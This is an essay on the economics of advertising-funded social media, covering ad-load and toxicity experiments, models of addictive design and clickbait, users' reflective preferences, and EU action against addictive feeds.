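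The second and third rows are almost equal. If users hardly react to more ads, it isn't obvious why Facebook tries to keep them longer, or why it limits ads to one item in eight. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, calculate that if Facebook and Instagram had to consider only users' direct reactions, their most profitable ad loads would be seven to ten times higher than they are. Starting from the 12.8% measured in the browser experiment, an increase that large would leave hardly any room for posts.

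Goodman and colleagues offer several reasons why Meta shows fewer ads than that. Meta fills its best slots with the most relevant ads, so additional ads are less relevant and earn less. Users also become less likely to click on any ad as the number of ads grows, which the industry calls ad blindness. Advertisers can move between Facebook and Instagram, so selling more ads on one can lower prices on the other. Finally, when people leave, the service becomes less useful to their friends, and an experiment that changes the ads of a few scattered users won't measure that loss.

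These limits affect ad load and time spent differently. Increasing either one produces more ads to sell, which can push prices down. But a user who stays longer at the same ad load sees no more ads per minute, so the operator avoids the extra ad blindness that a higher load causes. Once an operator has raised its ad load about as far as it profitably can, increasing time spent is likely to be the better source of growth. This supports the first step of the critics' argument, which ties advertising income to time spent. It also gives the operator a reason to improve targeting, which can raise ad prices and, if the swapping result holds, time spent as well.

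### How much the ads bother people

People who barely change their habits when ads disappear may not mind ads, or they may dislike them but have no better alternative, like the viewers in Anderson and Coate's model who endure an annoying programme. Time spent can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have also asked what the service is worth to people with and without ads.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked participants how much money they would want to give up Facebook for four weeks. Neither hiding nor swapping ads detectably changed their answers, though the sample was small for this purpose. Facebook's records allow a much larger comparison. Since 2013 the company has kept a random group of users who see almost no ads. It assigns users to the group when they open an account and doesn't tell them. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?*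 (2026) puts the group at roughly 14.5 million people.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 Facebook users in 13 countries in the spring of 2022. Of these users, 39,717 saw ads as usual and 13,449 were in a group that saw none. The survey asked each person whether they would stop using Facebook for a month in exchange for a random sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States and the equivalent elsewhere. Each answer had a 2% chance of being carried out, which gave people a reason to answer truthfully.

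The median user with ads wanted $31.04 to give up Facebook for a month, compared with $31.95 for the median user without ads. The difference is well within the margin of error. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that they would probably have detected a gap of $3.18, or about 10% of the service's value. But users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The researchers suggest that either ads are a small nuisance or the useful ones make up for the irritating ones. They also cite a search engine experiment in which people who saw more ads were more satisfied.

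Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. That alone is no reason to dismiss the result, and the independent browser experiment also found people fairly indifferent to ads. A more serious problem is that the survey could reach only people who still used Facebook. If ads had driven some users away, they would be missing only from the group that saw ads, and the comparison would understate how much ads bother people.

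Goodman and colleagues used the same ad-free group and estimated a much higher cost. They also paid a separate sample of people to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram, and used the results to calculate what charge would reduce use as much as the ads do. They estimated 68 cents per user per day on Facebook and 19 cents on Instagram. For Facebook that is $19 over four weeks, about six times the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they would probably have noticed.

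The samples explain some of the disagreement. For the Facebook part of their study, Goodman and colleagues recruited only people who used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day. These people averaged 70 minutes, so they would have seen more ads than most users. The study also counts any reduction in time on Facebook as harm. But someone who leaves Facebook because an ad led to a useful shop hasn't been harmed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that such departures account for some of the 9.4%. The lower estimate is probably closer to what ordinary users would say, although both methods have some bias. Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta in an antitrust case, though finding that ads do a lot of harm doesn't obviously flatter the company. Even so, they find that ads take away only about 17% of the value people get from Facebook.

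Attitudes to ads may differ in other media. Nils Wernerfelt, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, told Kellogg Insight that scrolling past an ad is very different from waiting for a badly targeted television commercial to end. Audio ads also force people to wait. In a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have indicated. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) explains that listeners may need time to notice a change in the number of ads, and that their habits adjust slowly.

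### Advertising against subscription

If people tolerate ads but resist paying money, advertising may suit both users and platforms fairly well. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this by simulating what would happen if Facebook dropped its ads and charged everyone the most profitable subscription fee.

In the simulation, advertising earned slightly more profit than subscriptions, but the difference was within the margin of error. Users spent more time on the ad-funded service, more of them found it worth using, and they got more consumer surplus, which is the value left after subtracting the price and the nuisance of ads. A subscription brought in more money per remaining user, but it drove many people away, which made the service less valuable to those who stayed. Advertising's main advantage for profit came from targeting, which lets an operator charge advertisers more for some audiences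 than for others.

The researchers also simulated a service that lets users choose between ads and a fee. About 17% chose to pay, and profit and consumer surplus hardly changed.

The profit result depends on an uncertain conversion. The experiment measured how much money people would accept to give up Facebook, but subscription revenue depends on how much they would pay to keep it, which is usually far less. The researchers estimated the second amount by multiplying the first by 0.05, a ratio taken from earlier survey work. By that rule, someone who wants $40 to leave for four weeks would pay $2 to stay. If the true ratio were 0.10, the same person would pay $4, and the most profitable fee would bring in roughly twice as much, well over what advertising earns. Users would probably still be better off with ads, because any fee high enough to raise substantial revenue would make some people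 leave, while ads drive away very few.

That conclusion assumes that both versions of Facebook would recommend the same posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues state this assumption, which limits how far any of these experiments can support the case against advertising finance. Their extension hid or replaced ads but left the rest of the feed alone. The people in Facebook's ad-free group also use a service designed by a company that depends on advertising. If the need for advertising income had led engineers to give too much weight to comments or viewing time, people with and without ads would both see the resulting posts, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the harm.

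The experiments therefore test whether ads annoy people, and on Facebook they seem to do so only mildly. To test directly whether advertising money distorts recommendations, researchers would need to change how a service earns its money, give its engineers time to adjust the ranking formula, and then compare what it recommends. Hiding the ads on an existing service can't show how its engineers would have built the feed if subscribers had been paying for it.

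## When income from attention rewards worse recommendations

A firm that earns money for each minute people spend on its service has a good reason to improve it, since people tend to spend more time on things they enjoy. But the firm can also gain by making the service worse. Suppose a video site replaces a clear ten-minute answer with half an hour of teasers that delay the answer. Viewers like the site less, but those who stay watch three times as much, so the change raises revenue if fewer than two thirds leave. Economists and computer scientists have built models of when this happens, some about the design of the service and others about the people who make its content.

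### A service that is worse but harder to put down

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) let each service choose a level of addictiveness, *d*. A higher *d* lowers the user's benefit from joining but raises the benefit of one more minute on the service. Their examples of features that do this include infinite scrolling and intrusive notifications. The user sees *d*, decides whether to join, and then decides how much attention, *a*, to give it. The service is free, and its income rises with *a*.

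One formula that behaves this way is *u* = 1 − exp(−(*a* − *d*)), where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. Attention also has a cost, because the user could have spent it on sleep, work or something else. Ichihashi and Kim plot the case where each unit costs 0.5. With an invented cost of 0.3, the user's net benefit is:

net benefit = 1 − exp(−(*a* − *d*)) − 0.3*a*

The user stops when one more unit of attention would bring a benefit of only 0.3, which happens at *a* = *d* + 1.20. The net benefit is then 0.34 − 0.3*d*.

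| Addictiveness | Attention spent | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.13 | 2.33 | 0 |

A monopoly would choose 1.13, because the user would refuse to join at anything higher. It then gets nearly twice as much attention as it would with the best version of its service, and the user is no better off than if they hadn't joined.

Ichihashi and Kim offer habit as one explanation for why people might give more time to something they value less. Early use raises the amount a person later needs to get the same satisfaction. In their account, people are far-sighted when deciding whether to sign up but short-sighted when deciding when to stop scrolling.

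This explanation assumes that users know their weakness and can protect themselves only by staying away. The model is too optimistic about people who don't foresee the habit, since they would join services that leave them worse off, and too pessimistic about people who can use an absorbing app for ten minutes and close it. It also leaves out features that make a service both better and more absorbing, such as a recommender system that finds better songs, and competition over those features improves the service.

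### Why competition can help or harm

Regulators often hope that competition will improve poor services. In this model, it has two opposing effects. A user with an alternative can more easily drop a bad service, which pushes addictiveness down. But rivals also compete for the same hours, and the more addictive service gets the larger share of them, which pushes addictiveness up. The outcome depends on how much attention the user has to spend. With the same formula and cost as before, the results are:

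| Attention available | Addictiveness, one service | User's net benefit | Addictiveness, two services | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.13 | 0 |

When a user has only 1 unit of attention to give, a monopoly gets all of it at zero addictiveness and has no reason to make its service more addictive. Two services would split that unit, and each could take some of the other's half by becoming slightly more addictive. They stop at an addictiveness of 0.17, where the user would be just as well off dropping one. The user ends up worse off than under the monopoly, despite having two services.

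With 2 units of attention available, the user has spare time for the monopoly to capture, so it raises addictiveness to 0.80. Competition helps here, because a user who is fed up with one of two services can spend the time on the other, and both services stop at 0.50. With 5 units, there is enough time for both services, so they don't have to compete for it and each behaves like a monopoly. This result depends on every unit of attention being equally burdensome to the user. If each further hour were more burdensome than the one before, two services would leave the user with some benefit.

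Ichihashi and Kim also consider services that have to pay to become more addictive, for instance by hiring engineers. If this is expensive enough, competition makes users worse off however much attention they have. The services would then earn more if they all agreed to a cap, because each spends money mainly to win back time from the others.

The case in which users have little attention to spare probably describes social media best in countries where most people already use several apps a day. It is therefore less certain that breaking up a large platform would improve its recommendations. That depends largely on whether the time people spend on a new rival would come from other apps or from the rest of their lives.

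### Limits on use and flat prices

In the model, a limit on use reduces the time people spend and also changes the design of the service. If a regulator caps attention at 1.20 units, a monopoly gains nothing by raising addictiveness above zero, and the user's net benefit rises from 0 to 0.34. With two services, cutting the available attention from 5 units to 1 lowers addictiveness from 1.13 to 0.17. Some addictiveness remains because the services still compete over how the user divides the time. Ichihashi and Kim note that a separate cap on each service could remove that motive too.

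Meta's settlement with the states, which gives teenagers a default limit of two hours a day, is closer to a cap on one company than to a cap on all screen time. The model implies that the limit will affect design only if teenagers would otherwise spend more than two hours. Limits that people set for themselves have even less effect in the model. One person's timer doesn't change a design that serves millions, so setting one doesn't get that person a better service, although everyone would benefit if all users did it.

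A firm that charges a flat price earns nothing from extra minutes of use, so it sets addictiveness to zero and charges the most that users will pay for the better service. In the example, a monopoly would charge 0.34. The user again gets no net benefit, but spends 1.20 units of attention instead of 2.33.

Ichihashi and Kim show that users can still be better off when services compete for attention instead of charging prices. Suppose two services compete for a user with 1 unit of attention to spend. If they charge flat prices, each charges 0.15 and the user nets 0.18. If they are free and earn their income from attention, the user nets 0.26, even though both are somewhat addictive. A user who drops one service can spend the freed time on the other, and extra time is worth more on an addictive service. This makes it easier for the user to leave, so each service has to offer a better deal. Ichihashi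 and Kim prove that users are always better off with the free services when there are at least two services and the total amount of attention is fixed.

The model thus supports the critics' claim that income from attention can lower quality. It doesn't support the conclusion that users would be happier paying, because a firm that improves its service can charge enough to keep the gain for itself.

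### Creators who respond to the formula

Recommendations can also get worse without any engineer intending it. Creators learn what the ranking formula rewards and make more of it, as YouTube's uploaders did with misleading thumbnails. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study this as a game between creators under the following assumptions:

- Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality and how many tricks, such as sensational headlines, to put into it.
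- Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but tricks are the cheaper way to do so.
- Users like quality and dislike tricks, and some tolerate tricks better than others.
- Users can judge an item before they consume it, and they refuse anything that would leave them worse off.
- The service knows each user's tolerance and shows the item with the highest engagement among those the user would accept.
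- Creators earn a fixed amount each time the service shows their item.

In one of their examples, the user's benefit is quality − tricks ÷ tolerance + a baseline, and engagement is quality + tricks. Suppose that the baseline is 1, every user's tolerance is 5, and tricks are free. An item made with no effort gives the user a benefit of 1 and scores 0 for engagement. By adding 5 units of tricks, its creator raises the score to 5 and cuts the user's benefit to 0, the lowest the user will accept. A rival can win by investing 0.2 in quality and adding 6 units of tricks, which raises the score to 6.2 and again leaves the user with a benefit of 0. However much creators invest in quality, they add enough tricks to keep the user's benefit at 0.

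If the service instead picked at random from the acceptable items, neither tricks nor quality would improve a creator's chances, so creators would make no effort and users would get the baseline benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tolerance and the baseline is positive, ranking by engagement always leaves users worse off than random recommendations would.

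The baseline matters a great deal. A friend's holiday photo may be worth seeing even if it took no effort, but a news report that took none is probably worth nothing. With a baseline of zero or less, both methods leave users with nothing. The result also weakens when users differ. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of users where engagement ranking does better or worse than random recommendations, depending partly on how far apart the users' tolerances are.

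Ranking by engagement can also work against the service's own interests. When users differ widely in how much they tolerate, it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, because each creator aims at a narrow group and has little reason to invest in quality for so small an audience. A service funded by advertising could then earn more by ranking on quality, if it could measure it. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that occasional feedback from users might be a good enough measure. When all users are alike, however, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality, and the conflict between the service's interests and users' interests remains.

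The model also implies that higher-quality content should contain more tricks, since users will tolerate more of them from a creator who has invested in quality. Immorlica and colleagues checked this against a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated posts from their own feeds. Posts that readers considered angrier tended to have more likes, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed (1 would be a perfect match). Likes are also a questionable measure of quality, because angry posts may get likes for their anger, in which case the correlation would not be evidence about quality.

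This game has no advertisers, and a subscription service that ranked by viewing time would face the same tricks from the same creators.

### Hiding toxic posts

Both models require content that people engage with more but value less. Toxic posts, such as insults and harassment, are an obvious candidate. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Jiménez-Durán, two of the researchers behind the hidden-ads experiment on Facebook, tested this with two colleagues in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (first circulated in 2022). They again used a browser extension, which for six weeks hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of participants, while a control group still saw them.

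People who saw less toxic material spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. Their own posts also became less toxic. By the income formula for an ad-funded service, an operator that showed people less toxic material would earn less, at least over six weeks.

The fall in use doesn't by itself show that toxic posts are bad for readers, who may enjoy a heated argument and miss it when it's gone. The researchers therefore ran a separate survey experiment. They found that toxic content arouses curiosity and that content can draw people in without making them better off. That pattern fits Ichihashi and Kim's idea of addictiveness.

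Reducing toxicity might benefit the operator in some ways that the experiment could not measure. The extension changed what a few scattered people saw, but their friends still saw and wrote the usual posts. If a platform reduced toxicity for everyone, and people responded by writing fewer toxic posts, the service might become more pleasant and attract people who now avoid it. Six weeks is also a short time to see whether anyone leaves for good. The experiment gives good evidence of a short-term incentive to keep toxic posts, but much weaker evidence about which policy is most profitable over several years.

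### What might hold a firm back

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a monopoly stops making its service more addictive once it has all the attention the user can spare, or once a more addictive service would make the user refuse to join. Real users can also refuse to join, but those who have already joined would leave behind their friends, photos and groups if they quit. The service can therefore get much worse before they leave.

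The threat of losing users may be a weak restraint. Rijo (2026), in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*, reported in October that, according to an internal Meta memo, users distrusted the company yet kept logging in. Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who cited the memo, argued that a decade of misinformation, scandals over teenagers' safety and cheap AI video had not driven away Meta's users or hurt its advertising business. He said Meta had consistently picked growth when forced to choose.

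The memo is consistent with the idea of a service that keeps people who would rather not be there, but it doesn't prove it. People can distrust Meta and still value Instagram, just as they distrust banks and phone companies whose services they find useful. The memo would be stronger evidence if it had found that users regretted the time they spent. Rising ad sales also don't show that poor content is harmless to the business, since Meta might have grown faster with better content.

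A small rise in the rate at which users leave can outweigh a gain in daily use. In a hypothetical example, a service loses 2% of its users each month, so the average user stays for 50 months. A new ranking formula increases daily use by 5% but raises monthly losses to 2.2%, which shortens the average stay to about 45 months. The average user then spends about 4.5% less time on the service in total. A two-week A/B test would easily detect the 5% gain but would probably miss the extra departures, which would amount to about one per thousand users in that time.

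A patient firm therefore has a reason to hold back, as YouTube may have done with tabloid videos. Immorlica and colleagues likewise suggest that ranking by engagement may fail to keep users in the long run, especially when they can switch to other services. But to hold back, managers have to believe in a loss that their tests can't measure. Restraint is also weakest when a firm is short of money or expects no rival to hold back.

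Advertisers provide another check because they don't want their brands to appear beside abuse, but their power varies. More than a thousand companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, but Facebook's revenue still grew that quarter because it had millions of smaller advertisers. X depended more on large brands, and in July 2023 Musk wrote that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. An operator may also be able to satisfy advertisers by keeping their ads away from offending posts, as X does, while leaving those posts in the feed. And advertisers are likely to object to violence and slurs long before they object to a feed that people find hard to stop using.

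### European action on addictive design

European regulators have decided not to rely on these restraints. The Digital Services Act already makes platforms responsible for their potential effects on users. In February 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had broken this law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that the app keeps "rewarding" people with new videos as they scroll and could push them into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok change its design or risk a fine of up to 6% of parent company ByteDance's global turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

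In July, the EU turned next to Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026) reports that the EU, in preliminary findings, called on Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion.

On November 6, the Commission turned from automatic play and endless scrolling, which determine how easily a person stops, to how TikTok chooses the next video. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports the Commission's view that TikTok's recommendation algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected these findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". Of the three cases, this one comes closest to addressing the ranking formula.

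The Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which concerns children's safety online, in September and the Digital Fairness Act on November 11. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that would create legal duties.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices that, according to the Act's explanatory memorandum, dates from before the "attention economy". Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", a term that most readily suggests decisions to buy something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that new wording in the draft makes clear that continuing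 to use a service counts as such a decision. A design that manipulates someone into scrolling for another half hour could then be an unfair practice even if the person never spends any money.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users.

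The dispute matters for the off switch for addictive features that the proposal would add (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). In Ichihashi and Kim's terms, a switch does more than a timer because it lowers addictiveness for the person who uses it. But it helps only if the person's far-sighted self uses it before their short-sighted self starts scrolling. If the features are on by default, many people who would benefit from turning them off may never do so.

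The proposal puts fewer limits on advertising. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the proposal would ban ads based on profiling when a trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, and ads that use sensitive data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising omits it. Platforms could therefore still earn more the longer people stay, subject to new rules on how they keep them there.

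Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some of the most widespread violations. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on the proposal when the Commission published it, and its rules would apply only 12 months after the final law came into force. Until then, the DSA is the Commission's main tool against addictive design.

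## What counts as a user's own interest

Critics of advertising finance argue that engagement departs from users' own interests. Those interests could be defined in at least four ways: what a person chooses, what the person says they want, what the person endorses on reflection, and what is good for the person. All four coincide when someone looks for a recipe, cooks it and enjoys the meal, but they differ in the cases that worry critics.

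### Four candidates and some hard cases

The first candidate is what economists call revealed preference, which means a person's wants as inferred from their choices. Most recommender systems make the same inference. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, describe the traditional task of "finding good items" for a user as close to revealed preference. They object that this approach neglects where preferences come from, how easily they change and how much they depend on context.

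A stated preference is what a person reports when asked. A reflective preference is what a person wants after thinking it over, including how they want to spend their time. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) connects this idea to the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. The last candidate, welfare, includes health, sleep, friendship and other things that may benefit people whether or not they want them.

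Suppose a man sits down to watch one video, watches for two hours and goes to bed annoyed with himself. His choices make the evening look like a success. He might also have said he liked each video if the service had asked, so his stated preferences about single videos could also miss that he didn't want to spend the evening this way. On reflection, he wishes he had stopped after twenty minutes. But regret is also an imperfect guide, since some people feel guilty about any leisure. His regret counts for more if he already wanted to stop early when he sat down, and if he would go to some trouble to make himself stop.

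A woman tells a news app that she wants serious foreign reporting, then opens only the football stories. The app could follow her clicks and drop foreign news, or follow her request and keep offering it. She may have asked for foreign news only because it sounded respectable. She may sincerely want to read it but feel too tired in the evening, or the app's foreign stories may be dull. Her clicks fit all three explanations, but dropping the stories would give her what she wants only if the first is true.

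A third person watches until two every morning, is happy with the habit and still endorses it after calm thought, although the lack of sleep is damaging his health. The habit is against his interest only by the welfare standard, and acting on that standard requires someone else to judge what is good for him.

Critics who say that feeds don't serve people's own interests usually mean by "interests" their reflective preferences, which are what people want when they think it over. These are hard to observe, so researchers ask people what they want or watch what they do when they can limit their own future choices.

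### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the guest had eaten salad instead, refilling the bowl would probably be right.

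Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and shows the user a stream of items:

- While the reflective self is interested, each item brings it an average value of *v*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
- After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough, and later items bring it nothing.
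- Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, and the user then goes on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.
- The reflective self foresees all this and visits only if it expects to gain overall.

For a user who visits, the averages are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

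The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the overrun. The table uses invented values of *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, so each wanted item produces a net gain of 1 and each unwanted item produces a loss of 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
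| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Two of these changes double viewing from 5 items to 10, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other eliminates it. An operator that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the operator wants only its users' happiness, but it still goes wrong because it treats viewing as a measure of happiness. A charity could make this mistake too, whereas Ichihashi and Kim's firm made its service addictive to earn more from attention.

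Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since what hooks the impulsive self may also please the reflective one. Suppose *q* stays at 0.8 and *v* rises with moreishness, with *v* = 2 + *p*. The net benefit then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at *p* = 0.55, before falling to zero when *p* is about 0.9. Engagement rises throughout, so it is a good guide to net benefit only until *p* reaches 0.55.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed isn't the best one for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best one or hold the user's interest for longer with less valuable items. For example, a long series of instructional videos holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items if one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, an operator can safely maximise engagement.

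A subscription service that relies on viewing data could end up with the same poor feed. Funding matters once the operator discovers the problem, because going back to the original feed would halve viewing, and an operator that sells ads by the minute would lose half its income. That operator would also have less reason than a subscription service to look for evidence of the problem.

The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Someone who thinks spontaneous pleasures count just as much would calculate the benefit differently.

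### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with users' own ratings (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, leaving out ads. Participants then rated each tweet and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They saw the tweets in random order and weren't told which feed each had come from.

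Readers rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary.) But they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the engagement feed contained more hostility towards readers' political opponents and left readers feeling worse about them.

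Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the service with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Revealed preference therefore clearly favoured the ranking, while stated preference barely did. The narrow margin in stated preference is a disappointing result for an elaborate prediction system, since a chronological feed takes no account of what the reader might like. But it doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking generally shows people things they don't want. On this evidence, revealed and stated preference conflict mostly over politics.

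Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person rated highest out of roughly twenty collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan, and its tweets made readers happier. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference may therefore give people more of what they already agree with.

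The simulation had only twenty tweets to choose from, and these may have included few civil posts from opponents, which users might welcome. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. Breaking ties against hostile tweets instead of at random greatly reduced hostility without making the selection more one-sided. The ratings are also quick answers to a long survey, so they are better evidence of stated preferences than of reflective ones.

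### Time people would rather not have spent

Paying for help to use an app less is stronger evidence of a reflective preference than complaining about the app. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe their 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

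The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Another randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Although they weren't paid to set limits, 89% did, and use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which people with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

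Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The effect measured directly in the experiment was smaller, at 22 minutes. Participants consistently underestimated their future use, so they may have set looser limits than they needed, and the model is designed to correct for such mistakes. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

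Participants weren't typical of American adults, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. The experiment also took place during the pandemic, before short videos were as widespread as they are now. All five named apps depended largely on advertising. The experiment didn't include a subscription service for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much of the overuse comes from the way the apps earn money.

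People can use an app too much and still value it highly. The researchers estimated the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, far less than most estimates of what social media is worth to its users. Paying people to cut back raised an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. It had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Many people wanted to use their phones less, but doing so for a few weeks brought them only modest benefits.

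### Platforms people use but would rather not have

Weak self-control is not the only reason people use a service they wish didn't exist. A student whose friends are all on Instagram may reasonably join to avoid missing out, and still prefer that nobody used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks, first alone and then after the researchers had asked the other participants at their university to do the same. Finally, they asked how much users would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants to deactivate together. As in the Facebook survey, some answers could lead to real payments and deactivations.

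| Four-week deactivation | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| After others are asked to quit too | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Both services are valuable by the usual measure, shown in the first row. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the service's existence. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and say it can affect even fully rational people. Students didn't object to phones or large technology companies in general, since they valued map apps positively by every measure.

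The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued Instagram even more negatively, so the negative values probably didn't come from doubt that the deactivation would happen. However, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked a simpler question, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with 57% of Instagram users who said the same of Instagram. Some TikTok users may have preferred a month off with their friends to losing the app for good.

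In Kleinberg's model and in Ichihashi and Kim's, users stay away from a service that would leave them worse off, so regular visits are at least a sign of some benefit. This doesn't hold for trapped users, who keep visiting because staying away while everyone else takes part would be even worse. Better recommendations might not free them, because their friends would still be using the service.

Bursztyn and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to make it more unpleasant not to use their products. Their example is the green bubble around messages from people without an iPhone. The bubble has acquired a stigma among teenagers. Apple earns most of its money by selling devices, so this incentive isn't limited to companies funded by advertising.

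### Whose judgement should count

If clicks are a poor guide to people's interests, someone has to decide what to use instead, and many people object that this is paternalistic. An engineer who shows a football fan more foreign news for the fan's own good is overriding the fan's choice, and people have a right to waste time. The engineer may also know no better than the fan what makes a good evening, and may be imposing the tastes of an educated minority.

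The objection is strongest against the welfare standard and weaker when an operator acts on what users have asked for. Allcott and colleagues say that policies should help people follow their own long-run preferences while preserving their agency. A limit that a user sets on Monday to bind herself on Tuesday fits that description, as does a feed that shows less celebrity gossip to people who have said they want less of it. Ranking by clicks isn't neutral between a person's wishes either, since it favors whichever one she acts on when she taps.

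Users' stated wishes and plans are an incomplete guide to their interests. About 42% of participants in the phone experiment didn't want to change how much they used their phones, so their stated wishes give no reason to intervene. Adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, so protecting them requires some judgement about their welfare. Plans can also be wrong, since someone who set a strict limit last week may have a good reason to break it today, such as helping a friend in trouble.

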